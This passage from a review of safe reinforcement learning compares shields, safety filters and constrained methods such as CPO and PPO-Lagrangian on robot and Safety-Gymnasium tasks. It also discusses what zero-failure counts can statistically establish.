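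The three methods share one guarantee, so they differed only in how well the agent learned. In the quadrotor task, replacement gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions. Projection often moved the agent to the edge of the safe set, which left few safe actions for the next step, and small numerical errors sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable. Masking was easy with a short list of actions but hard with continuous ones. Penalising the agent for each intervention improved reward and reduced interventions.

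The zero failures confirm that the software enforced the rule correctly, but they do not test the model, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the safety calculation assumed. Krasowski and colleagues also compared their methods only with unconstrained learning, so their benchmark does not show how much safer these methods are than CPO or a Lagrangian method.

### Shields and constrained methods on the same tasks

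*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) makes that comparison on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Goal and Circle. It counts cumulative failures for CPO, for an unconstrained agent trained with SAC (soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm), and for a SAC agent with a safety filter. One version of the filter checks an action by simulating what would follow, which makes the filter valid, and the agent using it had no failures during training. The other version relies on a learned estimate of safety, and the agent using it had far fewer failures than CPO and unfiltered SAC but still had some. The agent with the valid filter earned at least as much reward as the others.

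This is the clearest evidence that a theorem's assumptions matter in practice, because the guarantee applies to only one of the two versions. However, that version could run the simulator forward before acting, which CPO could not do.

In tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent with a risk budget stayed safe and earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in every environment. The other two methods appeared to learn the constraint but never learned to maximize reward. They did not have the exact transition probabilities that the shield requires.

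Learning the model removes this advantage, but failures early in training return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) compares such a shield with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and two other shields, averaging over five runs. At the end of training, its shield prevented every failure, although the underlying policy was unsafe without it. Failures occurred earlier in training, while the model was still inaccurate. The main results table omits them because it covers only the end of training.

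*CAPSULE* corrects the agent's actions using a model learned from data before training. In simulated robot tasks with five seeds and a million steps, it had far fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. TRPO-Lagrangian had the most failures on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and earned more reward by ignoring the constraint. The Lagrangian methods' good results in Safety Gym therefore do not carry over to every task.

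*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an adversary that pushes the robot towards failure. It tests its method, JointSAC, on three standard walking tasks and eight speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds. The comparison methods are safety filters, two Lagrangian methods and PCPO, a trust-region method from OmniSafe. JointSAC's cost per episode came close to zero, which is a good result in a harder setting, but a valid shield guarantees a cost of exactly zero.

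### What a count of failures can prove

A run without failures does not prove a bound on the failure probability. If a single policy completes 10,000 independent episodes without a failure, its failure probability is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But the policy changes during training. In Safety Gym, each policy for the point and car robots ran for 30 episodes before the next update, and 30 episodes without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above about 9.5% at the same confidence level. With so few episodes per policy, the experiment cannot confirm that every policy's failure probability is below 1%, however many updates it includes.

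The Safety Gym result shows that CPO's proposition is a poor guide to how CPO behaves on those tasks, but it does not refute the proposition. The proposition assumes exact costs and advantages, which the tested algorithm only estimates, and its slack allows even policies with very high costs.

Differences in prior knowledge make the counts hard to compare across families of methods. A simulator can readily supply an exact model, as in MiniGridSafe, but real equipment cannot. The counts also depend on when counting starts. In one quadrotor test in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fixed-penalty agents start from a policy that standard reinforcement learning has already trained to follow a path. This avoids a poor start, but a count that begins there leaves out any crashes during the earlier training.

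Most of the recent comparisons also come from papers that introduce one of the methods being compared, and a method's developers know best how to tune it. Tests on physical machines are rare. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) includes one, on a real cart that balances a pole, alongside four simulated tasks. The cart test compares action replacement, projection, penalties and a Lagrangian method on the same motors and sensors.
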